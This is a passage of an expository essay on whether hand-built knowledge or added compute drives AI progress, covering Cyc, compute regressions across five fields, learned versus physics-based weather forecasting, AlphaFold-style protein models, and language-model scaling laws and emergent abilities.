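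The number of assertions is a poor measure of knowledge. Cyc would need about 50 million assertions to record that no mouse is a moose, and the same for every other pair among 10,000 groups of animals and plants. A single rule can replace them by stating that two groups do not overlap unless one contains the other. Exceptions, on the other hand, increase the count. The critic in Afflictor describes a snowballing burden of rules and exceptions, since a statement about how many legs a cat has does not hold for every cat.

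Liu reports that Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough that never came. Under the original timetable, Cyc should have been well into its decade of reading by 2003, but Feigenbaum (2003) wrote that programs could not yet read and understand as well as a human. He thought they handled grammar superbly but lagged in connecting words to the world. The number of assertions Cyc was expected to need had also grown, and Liu quotes Lenat as saying that it would need 100 million to reason as people do.

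In 2016 Lenat declared Cyc ready for practical use, and a company called Lucid began to sell it. Goldman Sachs had used it for internal monitoring, and the Cleveland Clinic worked with Lucid on finding patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Lucid had to add new medical information to the knowledge base for the clinic's project and build a new interface for doctors' questions. People extend ordinary expert systems in the same way, but a program that had passed the predicted threshold should have been able to learn much of the material by reading.

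Evidence of how well Cyc reasons is mostly anecdotal. In 2003 Lenat announced that Cyc had predicted the anthrax letters of 2001 six months in advance. A critic points out that Cyc had also suggested that Al Qaeda might bomb the Hoover Dam with trained dolphins. A single success is weak evidence without a count of all the predictions Cyc made.

### The case for explicit knowledge

Cyc's supporters value it more for reliability than for breadth. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this argument in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). Language models produce plausible answers that may be wrong, and nobody can easily check how they arrived at them. A system that reasons from explicit statements can show each step and the source of each fact. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two approaches rather than replacing language models with Cyc.

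Deduction is especially appealing for long arguments. If each step is right 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps is right only about 37% of the time, while a chain of valid deductions from true statements is always right. Deduction can still give wrong conclusions when it relies on false statements or rules with forgotten exceptions, though it helps people find these errors. It is most useful when somebody will check the reasoning, as in choosing patients for a trial, and Lucid advertised checkable reasoning to hospitals.

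Explicit reasoning also takes a lot of compute. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that reasoning in a logic expressive enough to capture ordinary English is normally far too slow, although they say that Cyc's engineers found ways around this. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted in 1987 that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs of them. By the same arithmetic, 30 million entries allow 900 trillion. Stephen Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, agrees that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, and thinks that Lenat at first saw finding correct inferences as the main problem. If Cyc's compute did not keep up with its knowledge, its performance could have stayed flat even though the knowledge was sound.

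### Saturation or an unreached threshold

Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and perhaps never will, and that the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made this worse. He writes that there is still no evidence of general intelligence in the system. This is a fair verdict on the project, but it doesn't settle whether adding more knowledge would eventually produce large gains. If Sutton is right that hand-built knowledge plateaus, it would not. Cyc's supporters could reply that the system hasn't yet reached the point where gains start to rise. Flat results so far are consistent with both views.

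Cycorp could have helped settle this by deleting knowledge, as Schaeffer and Marsland did with Phoenix. Its engineers could have removed three-quarters of the assertions at random, then half, then none, and had each version read the same new articles. If the full version had extracted many more correct facts per article than the half-sized one, adding knowledge would still have been improving the results. If the two had done equally well, more hand entry would have looked pointless, at least at that scale. Cycorp does not appear to have published such a test.

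Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 prediction was specific enough to test, and it failed. A frame holds several facts, so the million frames they forecast might correspond to several million assertions. Cyc now has 30 million assertions and has taken ten times the forecast labour, yet people were still adding its knowledge by hand in 2016. A threshold at 100 million assertions remains possible, but there is little reason to believe in it, because Lenat and Feigenbaum based their original estimate on what people know, while the larger number seems to have been proposed only after the smaller one had failed.

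Their claim that a program needs a large hand-built store of facts before it can learn much from text has held up less well, since language models learn from text without one. These models do support the other half of the argument, that competent behaviour in unfamiliar situations takes very broad knowledge.

For narrow expert systems, the evidence for diminishing returns is better but still indirect. XCON's maintenance costs are well documented, and the explanations for why they grew with its size are convincing. But the evidence lacks a series of accuracy figures on a fixed set of orders as DEC added rules. DEC could have produced one with little effort, since it had the orders and the old versions of the program.

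## Weather forecasting and protein structure: built-in science and learned models

Weather services compare each forecast with the weather that followed, and American records of these comparisons go back to the 1970s. In protein research, the CASP contest scores predicted structures against newly measured ones every two years. Early programs in both fields had a great deal of science written into them, and learned models have recently replaced part of it.

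### Five fields measured the same way

Thompson and colleagues plotted performance against the logarithm of compute in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure and oil exploration, and fitted a straight line to each.

| Field | Measure of compute | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1957–2019 | Positions per second | 31 | 242 Elo | 88% |
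| Go, from 1990 | Operations per second | 104 | 246 Elo | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | Capacity of the weather service's computers | 22 | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein structure | Processors × speed × running time | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil drilling at BP | Capacity of BP's computers | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

Forecasts four to seven days ahead improved by similar amounts, 0.30 to 0.36 °F. Thompson and colleagues conclude that returns are log-linear in all five fields. They also fitted power laws, with very small exponents of 0.02 to 0.11. For three-day forecasts, the power law explains 92% of the variation and the log-linear fit explains 94%, so it is hard to tell from these data which is right.

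Each gain in weather forecasting takes so much compute because a forecasting model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their size in every dimension takes about eight times the compute. On the fitted line, that corresponds to a 0.3 °F reduction in error. Forecasters would like boxes 1 km wide, with more levels and variables, which would take about 2,000 times the compute. On the same line, this would reduce the error by 1.1 °F, compared with a three-day error of 3.0 °F in 2017.

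The oil result is the weakest of the five. Oil companies send sound waves into the ground and compute a picture of the rock from the echoes. BP's computing capacity grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, so a gain of 43 percentage points per tenfold increase implies a total rise of 228 points in the success rate. That is possible only because the regression also includes a downward trend of 14 points a year, or 294 points over the same period, as easy sites run out. BP's computing capacity grew so steadily that the calendar year alone accounts for 94% of the variation in the logarithm of that capacity, which leaves little basis for separating the effect of computing from the downward trend. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four companies but dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data and Chevron because its recorded success rate kept jumping between 0 and 100%.

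### How much of the credit belongs to compute

When a regression "explains" 94% of the variation, the points lie close to the line. This doesn't mean that compute caused 94% of the improvement, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same decades will produce a good fit.

Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo a year on average, while the logarithm of their compute rose by 0.14 a year. Dividing one by the other gives 269 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. A regression would give roughly that number even if all the gains had come from better programming rather than faster machines. The actual estimate was 242. For three-day forecasts, the same division gives 0.35 °F, and the estimate was 0.33. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) recount in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that observations, the methods for feeding them into models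 and the models' physics all improved meanwhile.

Thompson and colleagues anticipated the objection, and answer mainly that engineers in these fields have already established by experiment that more compute improves results. The US weather service, for instance, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast gets better, and it uses such tests to justify buying new machines. Thompson and colleagues also note that owners have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these systems, which would make little sense if the extra compute did nothing.

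Thompson and colleagues also reran the regressions on changes from one data point to the next, which removes a shared trend. The chess estimate fell from 242 Elo to 93, Go from 246 to 209, three-day forecasts from 0.33 °F to 0.21 °F and oil from 43 points to 22. The protein estimate rose slightly, but it was based on only four differences. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers consider this test too strict, since programmers may need years to take full advantage of a new machine. That is fair, but it also means that part of what they credit to compute is programmers' work. They acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they credit computing power together with the algorithm changes needed to use it.

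The experiments and the spending are good evidence that compute helps, but they don't show how much it helps when the method stays the same. The paper's appendix has a result on this from Rosetta@home, a project that runs on volunteers' computers and used one method to generate more and more candidate structures for each protein. Thompson and colleagues describe the gain as 3% to 8% per tenfold increase in compute, but the coefficients in their table are 0.003 to 0.008. These are apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gain would be 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. For the hardest proteins, the kind used in the main regression, it would be 0.3 points, compared with 6.7 in that regression.

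The comparison isn't exact, because Rosetta@home used its compute on each prediction, while DeepMind's AlphaFold systems used much of theirs for training. But the five models in the main regression also used different methods. AlphaFold 1 predicted the distances between parts of a protein and then adjusted a structure to fit them, according to *Before and after AlphaFold2*. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, call AlphaFold 2 a completely different model from AlphaFold 1. The 6.7 points therefore include the effect of that redesign. Swapping programs and machines, as in chess, could have measured this effect separately.

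### Weather from equations and weather from archives

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and applies the equations of motion in short time steps. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) divides the atmosphere into boxes about 9 km wide on 137 levels and uses steps of 450 seconds, according to *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026). A ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps. ECMWF also runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, which multiplies the computation.

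A learned weather model is a neural network that learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. It has no equations of motion. Messori and colleagues report that DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's best single physics forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. GenCast, a learned ensemble also from DeepMind, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 such combinations.

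ECMWF put its learned model, AIFS, into daily service on 25 February 2025. In ECMWF's own evaluation, reported in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), AIFS beats the physics model for the vast majority of variables and lead times, and its forecasts come out earlier. A 51-member ensemble version followed on 1 July 2025, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026).

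These models also need far less compute per forecast. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, note that a learned model can produce a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor, while a physics model needs a supercomputer. Training takes additional compute, but a weather service can reuse the trained network every day. Nobody could have predicted this from the line that Thompson and colleagues fitted, because on that line better forecasts always take more compute.

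Much of the physics has moved to an earlier stage, though. Most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produced by running a physics model over old observations and correcting the model towards them. Most also start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions prepared by a physics-based system. Stockfish's first network similarly depended on the hand-written evaluation. Models that forecast directly from observations have begun to appear, but they didn't produce the operational results above.

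The same dependence makes the learned models harder to evaluate, because many studies score forecasts against ERA5, the dataset these models were trained to predict. One study in the review by Messori and colleagues used measurements from weather stations in California instead. For surface wind, the learned models were about as accurate as the global physics models and clearly less accurate than a high-resolution regional one.

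### Who forecasts record heat better

A model that learns only from past data might struggle with weather outside the range of that data. The largest test that Messori and colleagues found, by Zhang and colleagues, supports this. ECMWF's physics model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than GraphCast and two other learned models at nearly all lead times, although the learned models did better on ordinary days. The test included 162,751 heat records at grid points on land in 2020 alone.

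Wessel and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair. The learned models in it predict a single value and were trained to minimise squared error, which rewards them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 40 °C and a 70% chance of 34 °C, and the local record is 38 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 35.8 °C, so the model would not predict a record even if it had the probabilities right. A single run of a physics model produces one of the possible outcomes, which is sometimes a record.

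They instead compare ensembles with ensembles, testing two learned ones, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on record heat over land in 2022. On a standard score for the probability of a record three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 did 24% better than ECMWF's physics ensemble and WeatherGen did 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction cut the physics ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, so much of that gap came from a bias that forecasters already know how to fix. But the corrected physics ensemble still scored worse than both learned models on the probability score.

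Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, applied several scores to the same single-valued forecasts and found that which forecasts ranked best depended on how the score treated false alarms.

| Error | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error, record days only | Threshold-weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed record | 39 °C | 41 °C | 4 | 1 |
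| False alarm | 41 °C | 39 °C | Not counted | 3 |

The physics model predicts record-breaking weather more often, so it has more false alarms, while the learned models have more misses. A score that gives more weight to misses favours the physics model, and one that gives more weight to false alarms tends to favour the learned models. The right weighting depends on who is using the forecast. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply should worry more about misses, and a company that would have to shut a factory should worry more about false alarms.

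The reported weakness of learned models on record heat seems to come largely from single-valued forecasts and the choice of score. Wessel and colleagues tested only one year and one kind of extreme, so their result can't be extended to wind or rain. In the studies that Messori and colleagues reviewed, learned models consistently predicted the paths of tropical cyclones well but often underestimated their intensity.

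### What AlphaFold 2 knew about proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In the 2020 CASP contest, AlphaFold 2 predicted the position of the chain's backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entrant had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

Jumper and colleagues built several pieces of science into the network. The most important input is evolutionary data in the form of an alignment, a table of related sequences lined up position by position. Related proteins in different species usually keep the same shape, so if two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch.

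The network also keeps an entry for every pair of amino acids and updates these entries in triangles, each linking three amino acids. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 4 from C, then A and C can't be more than 9 apart. The triangle updates make this rule easy for the network to learn but don't enforce it. The final stage treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that can move and turn, and it works the same way whichever direction the protein faces.

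Jumper and colleagues left out other knowledge that older programs contained, such as a formula for hydrogen bonds. AlphaFold 2 still predicts these bonds correctly. Training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores.

To see which parts mattered, they retrained the network with components removed and found that many of them contributed. Either of two kinds of triangle update was enough for high accuracy, but using both worked better. They also reran the finished system with fewer sequence databases. Removing one large database lowered the accuracy score by 0.4 points out of 100, removing another lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Whichever of the two is added first therefore adds more than 5 points, and the second adds less than 1. Hand-built chess knowledge is hard to plot for the same reason, because the measured gain from each piece depends on the order in which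 the pieces are added. A few proteins accounted for most of the loss in accuracy.

Accuracy drops sharply when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 related sequences, and sequences beyond about 100 add little. To explain this, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) present evidence in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* that the network has learned an approximate version of the energy function that determines a protein's shape, and that it needs the evolutionary data mainly to find the right region to search. On this account, the alignment serves part of the purpose that tree search serves in chess.

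### Taking the biology out

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, replaced AlphaFold 2's final stage with diffusion, a general method also used to generate images. It starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. AlphaFold 3 kept the pair table and triangle attention, one of the two triangle updates. Newer systems such as OpenFold3 still use triangle attention, and *TurboPairFormer* (2026) describes a faster way to calculate it.

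Triangle attention takes much more computation than ordinary attention. Ordinary attention compares every position in a chain of $N$ positions with every other, which takes about $N^2$ comparisons. Triangle attention does this once for each of the $N$ rows of the pair table, so it takes about $N^3$ comparisons, and doubling the length of the protein multiplies the work by about eight.

Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removes the alignment, the pair table and the triangle updates, leaving standard transformer blocks. The network learns that a protein's orientation doesn't matter from randomly rotated training examples, rather than having this fact built in. ESMFold, an earlier system from Meta, drops the alignment but keeps the pair table and triangle updates. The table gives average scores out of 100 on two sets of proteins, of which CASP14 is the harder.

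| Model | CAMEO22 (183 proteins) | CASP14 (70 proteins) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 84.4 | 78.3 |
| ESMFold | 82.6 | 62.2 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 74.6 | 51.3 |
| SimpleFold, 360 million | 78.2 | 58.5 |
| SimpleFold, 1.6 billion | 79.9 | 63.0 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion | 80.2 | 63.9 |

The largest SimpleFold model reaches 95% of AlphaFold 2's score on the easier test set but only 82% on the harder one, CASP14. Its CASP14 score is about the same as ESMFold's, which suggests that scale and data can replace the triangle updates more easily than the alignment. Between 360 million and 3 billion parameters, each doubling in size added about 1.8 points on CASP14. At that rate, matching AlphaFold 2 would take eight more doublings, to nearly 800 billion parameters. This extrapolation is crude, especially because the largest model also had about four times as much training data as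 the others.

SimpleFold also relies on more biological knowledge than its design suggests. Every version, including the smallest, processes the protein sequence with a separate 3-billion-parameter language model already trained on protein sequences, and so on the results of evolution. Only about 160,000 of SimpleFold's training structures came from experiments. The rest, nearly 9 million for the largest version, were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. Wang and colleagues have shown that a plain transformer can learn much of what the specialised networks had learned. To show that the specialised designs were unnecessary in the first place, they would have to train SimpleFold on the experimental structures alone.

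### Where built-in science still pays

Built-in knowledge helps most clearly when data is scarce. AlphaGo Zero could produce another million games by running longer, but a laboratory may need months or years to determine one protein structure. Jumper and colleagues credit their geometric design with making AlphaFold 2 learn far more efficiently from the structures available. That design saved slow experiments, whereas KataGo's hand-designed inputs saved compute, which gets cheaper. The same geometric knowledge became less valuable to the next team once AlphaFold 2 had filled public databases with good predictions.

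Physical constraints matter when a result must be physically possible as well as accurate. AlphaFold 2 can break the protein chain's chemical bonds while predicting its structure, so its last step adjusts the atoms with a conventional physics model. This removes the impossible bonds but doesn't improve the accuracy scores. In weather forecasting, Messori and colleagues cite a learned regional model that missed the strongest winds of the storm Poly and violated basic balances between the forces in the air. Such errors matter to an engineer calculating the load on a bridge, though they may not matter for forecasting tomorrow's temperature.

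Rare events are harder to judge, because an event that is new to one region may have happened in others. When researchers trained the learned model FourCastNet without any strong tropical cyclones, it predicted storms of the highest category poorly. But GraphCast and AIFS predicted the 2024 Dubai downpour up to eight days ahead, even though it brought about twice as much rain as any event in that region's training data. The researchers who studied these forecasts think the models had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Equations should have their greatest advantage when the training data contains no similar events from any region, which may become more common as the climate warms.

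Forecasters can combine physics models with learned ones. In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), a learned model steers ECMWF's physics model only in patterns roughly 1,900 km across or larger, so it can use a coarse grid of about 120 km. The physics model's equations supply the finer detail. During the North China floods of July 2023, a regional physics model that took its surrounding weather from a learned model gave useful forecasts of extreme rain 8.5 days ahead instead of 3. Messori and colleagues found some of the largest and most consistent gains in hybrids like these, although many of the studies compared the hybrid only with the physics model it was built on.

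## Language models: smooth loss and sudden jumps in test scores

Learned models of weather and proteins still depend on a good deal of earlier science, but language programs kept much less of what people had worked out. Engineers spent decades writing rules of grammar and pronunciation into speech recognition and translation systems. Systems that estimated probabilities from recorded speech and text then replaced most of those rules, and today's language models developed from these statistical systems. Their average prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, but their scores on particular tests sometimes stay near zero and then jump. Researchers disagree about what the jumps mean.

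### From rules to counts

A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Speech recognition systems were the first to use such models, which helped them choose between phrases that sound alike. The early ones were n-gram models, which are tables of how often each short sequence of words occurs in a large collection of text. Without any hand-written rules of grammar, an n-gram model gives "minister" a high probability after "the prime" because the sequence is common.

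In 2005 Franz Och of Google showed a translation workshop a chart on which accuracy kept rising with the number of training words, up to more than a trillion. According to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023), the audience realised within about a minute that years of research no longer mattered. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes Google's method, which used up to 2 trillion tokens of text and stored as many as 300 billion word sequences. Saphra and colleagues report that translation quality rose with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each doubling of the text improved quality by about the same amount.

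Brants and colleagues also found that careful statistics mattered less as the training text grew. An n-gram model needs some way to handle sequences that don't appear in its training text. The standard method, Kneser-Ney smoothing, makes sophisticated adjustments to the counts. Google's substitute, Stupid Backoff, takes less computation and came close to the same quality once there was enough training data.

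Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how the scores of two translation methods changed with the amount of training text. They trained English–Spanish systems on eleven amounts of text, each twice the previous one, and scored them with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. The table shows results for three of the eleven amounts.

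| Training text, in millions of words | Statistical system | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The statistical system gained 1.4 points per doubling of the training text over the first six doublings and 0.9 over the last four, so its curve is nearly log-linear but bends slightly. The neural network gained 4.0 and then 1.4 points per doubling over the same ranges, and overtook the statistical system at about 15 million words. Anyone with only a few million words would have had good reason to reject neural networks. With the smallest amount of text, the network translated a phrase about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination.

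By contrast, researchers often used hand-built linguistic structure to improve systems trained on small amounts of text, and Google tested the promising ideas at full scale, according to Saphra and colleagues. Google's last statistical translation system was still a lookup table of phrases. Grammar may still have been useful at scale, since Koehn and Knowles note that syntax-based systems had beaten phrase-based ones for Chinese–English and German–English. But Google Translate switched to neural networks in 2016, and research on the statistical approach soon faded. Most of the world's estimated 7,000 languages still have too little text to train on, and methods that rely less on scale remain useful for them.

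### The scaling law for loss

Developers measure a language model's prediction error by its loss. For each token in a test text, they take the probability *p* that the model gave it based on the preceding text, then average −ln *p* over the whole text. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30.

As training compute *C* grows, loss follows a curve of the form

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

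The constant *E* is the irreducible loss. No model could always predict the next word, because a writer could reasonably have chosen any of several words. The second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as a power law, similar to the power-law growth of playing strength in small board games.

Suppose *E* is 1.9, the reducible loss starts at 1.6, and α is 0.154. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.48, the second by 0.34 and the third by 0.24, so returns measured in loss are saturating. But each tenfold increase removes the same 30% of the remaining reducible loss, so the logarithm of the reducible loss falls in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

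The compute needed to reduce loss depends greatly on the exponent. At 0.154, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, as Fogelson and colleagues calculate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, obtained 0.093 in their own small experiments, which would raise the factor to about 1,700. The two exponents are only loosely comparable because they come from different training text and different ways of splitting it into tokens.

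Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early version of the law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models and comparatively little for more text. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Under this "Chinchilla" rule, named after a model they trained, a developer with 100 times the compute makes the model 10 times as large and trains it on 10 times as much text.

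Gundlach and colleagues summarise the problems that later studies found with the 2020 exponents. Kaplan's team had used small models, had left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, and had kept the length of the training warm-up period constant at every size. Their rule fitted their own data well, and in the range they tested it is almost as efficient as the later one. It wastes much computing power only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a typical leading model of 2023, a few orders of magnitude beyond that range, following the old rule would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

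The 2022 results also needed correction. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce one of Hoffmann's fits and judged its published error margins implausibly narrow. The Chinchilla rule also minimises only training compute, not the compute needed to run the model. A developer who expects to run a model billions of times can save money overall by training a smaller one for longer, the same trade-off that Jones measured in Hex.

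Better training text also shifts the curve. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of 3 of one another in compute efficiency, while the creators of a newer, more carefully selected collection claimed a tenfold gain. Selecting text takes human work, but it doesn't put rules about language into the model.

### A hundred steps without a mistake

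Most people care less about loss than about whether a model can do things like add large numbers or write a working program. Test scores for such tasks often looked much less smooth than loss. Wei and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it.

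Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many jumps come from the researcher's choice of scoring rule. A rule that gives credit only for a completely correct answer can turn steady improvement into a jump. When they rescored the same outputs with partial credit, the improvement looked smooth.

Suppose an answer takes 100 steps, every step has to be right, and mistakes occur independently. If the chance of a mistake at each step is *e*, the whole answer is right with probability $(1-e)^{100}$. The table also includes shorter and longer answers.

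| Error per step | 10 steps all right | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Each row represents a tenfold cut in errors. The share of steps that are right rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, so progress seems to be levelling off by that measure. Over the same rows, the share of 100-step answers the model completes rises from about 0% to 37% to 90%. For 1,000-step answers, the jump comes one tenfold cut later.

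A tester could easily miss the early progress. At a success rate of 0.003%, a model needs more than 30,000 attempts on average to get one correct answer, so it would almost certainly score zero on a 200-question test. Measuring the probability that the model gives to each correct step would reveal the improvement with far fewer questions.

Fogelson and colleagues extend this argument from steps to compute. They treat the loss on each token as roughly its error rate, so the chance of getting *T* tokens right is $e^{-LT}$, where *L* is the reducible loss. This chance follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, which would explain why scores on many tests do too.

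But with realistic numbers the curve is gentle. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% requires cutting *L* by a factor of 22, whatever the length of the answer. With an exponent of 0.154, that takes about 500 million times the compute. If a score rises that far within a tenfold or hundredfold increase in compute, all-or-nothing scoring of average loss can't explain it. The error on the tokens that matter for the task must have fallen much faster than the average, which is possible because the digits in sums make up a tiny share of ordinary text. So Schaeffer and colleagues can be right that the scoring rule sharpens the jump, even if the model's skill at the task also improves unusually fast.

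Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by their loss during training rather than by their size. On certain tasks, performance stayed at the level of random guessing until loss fell below a threshold, and then improved, under both continuous and all-or-nothing scoring rules. However, the improvement may not look abrupt when plotted against compute, because loss falls so slowly.

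All-or-nothing scoring can be reasonable. Someone who asks for a bank balance can't use an answer with only nine of its ten digits correct, so for that person the jump is real. The dispute matters more for forecasting. If error per step falls smoothly, developers can measure it in small models and estimate when larger ones will start to get long answers right. They can't do this if the ability depends on a threshold that small models never reach. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so it can rule out long tasks that a model could finish by noticing and correcting its own mistakes.

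### A smooth curve made of steps

Michaud and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that sudden abilities and smooth loss could result from the same process. In their theory, a language model learns many separate skills, each all at once, starting with those needed most often in the training text. They also assume that the frequencies of these skills follow Zipf's law, so the *k*-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-a}$.

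If a model has learned the *n* most common skills, its reducible loss comes from the rest. Adding up their frequencies gives

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-a} \approx \frac{n^{-(a-1)}}{a-1},$$

provided *a* is greater than 1. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to the size of the network, and loss falls as a power law with exponent *a* − 1. With *a* at 1.1, doubling the network removes about 7% of the reducible loss. Thousands of small steps add up to what looks like a smooth curve, in the way that single grains make a smooth-looking slope of sand.

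On this account, the shape of a test's score curve depends on the skills the test requires. Scores on a test of one rare skill should jump when the model learns that skill, while scores on a test that draws on thousands of skills should improve gradually. The model should be unable to answer a question that requires five skills together until it has learned the rarest of them. Loss would then be of little help in predicting when a particular ability will appear, unless one also knows how common the skill is in the training text.

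Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial data. It is harder to test on real tasks, because nobody has a list of the skills that language requires. Neumann and Gros tested it on their Connect Four networks, which should have had low error on board positions up to some rank and high error beyond it. Instead, error rose gradually with rank. They think this is probably because positions aren't independent skills, since learning one helps with similar ones. The same is surely true of much of language, so the theory's assumption that skills are independent may be its least realistic. The theory's main idea, that models learn the most common skills first, doesn't depend on that assumption.

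### Methods that gain more from more compute

The scaling law holds the method fixed. Researchers usually measure a better method by the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for a given loss. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published models that this factor reached about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find those gains by removing a small transformer's improvements one at a time. These included newer activation functions, ways of encoding word order, and optimisers. Most reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 2. The separate savings multiply to a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements combined saved only a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the kind of neural network that transformers replaced. The improvements partly overlap, as hand-written chess features do.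 Multiplying separately measured savings, as Wu did for KataGo, can therefore overstate the total.

They then compared the two kinds of network at several sizes. At a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a loss of 2.5, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage grew because its loss fell with a steeper exponent. If an old method has exponent $\alpha_1$ and a new one a larger exponent $\alpha_2$, setting their losses equal shows that the saving grows in proportion to

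$$C^{\,1-\alpha_1/\alpha_2}.$$

With invented exponents of 0.10 and 0.15, the new method's saving grows as the cube root of compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes the saving ten times as large. The method and the compute each make the other more valuable, so how much better the method is depends on how much compute is used.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of a leading model in 2023.

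| Change of method | Reduction in compute at the 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| 2020 rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total, counted in doublings. For a small training run of $10^{16}$ operations, the same progress may amount to only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that would follow from Moore's law over ten years. A university group and a large company can get very different benefits from the same published method.

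These large factors rest on a long extrapolation. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the fitted curves begin at a millionth of the 2023 compute level. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in exponents by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain. The totals are much less certain than the share due to those two changes.

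Ho and colleagues had looked for changes in the exponents and found them negligible. Their data came from published models, in which newer methods and more compute tend to arrive together, so it is easy to mistake a benefit that grows with compute for one that grows with time. Controlled experiments avoid that problem but use tiny models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the result of Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive, which seems too strong for evidence of this kind. Another explanation it offers for the pattern is that researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were working with ever more compute. If compute had stayed constant, they might have found methods that help small models more. Christiano raised the same possibility about chess programs adapted to bigger computers.

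The apparent rate of progress also depends on which models are compared. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network for each token, that are given more compute each year. Even with no new inventions, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

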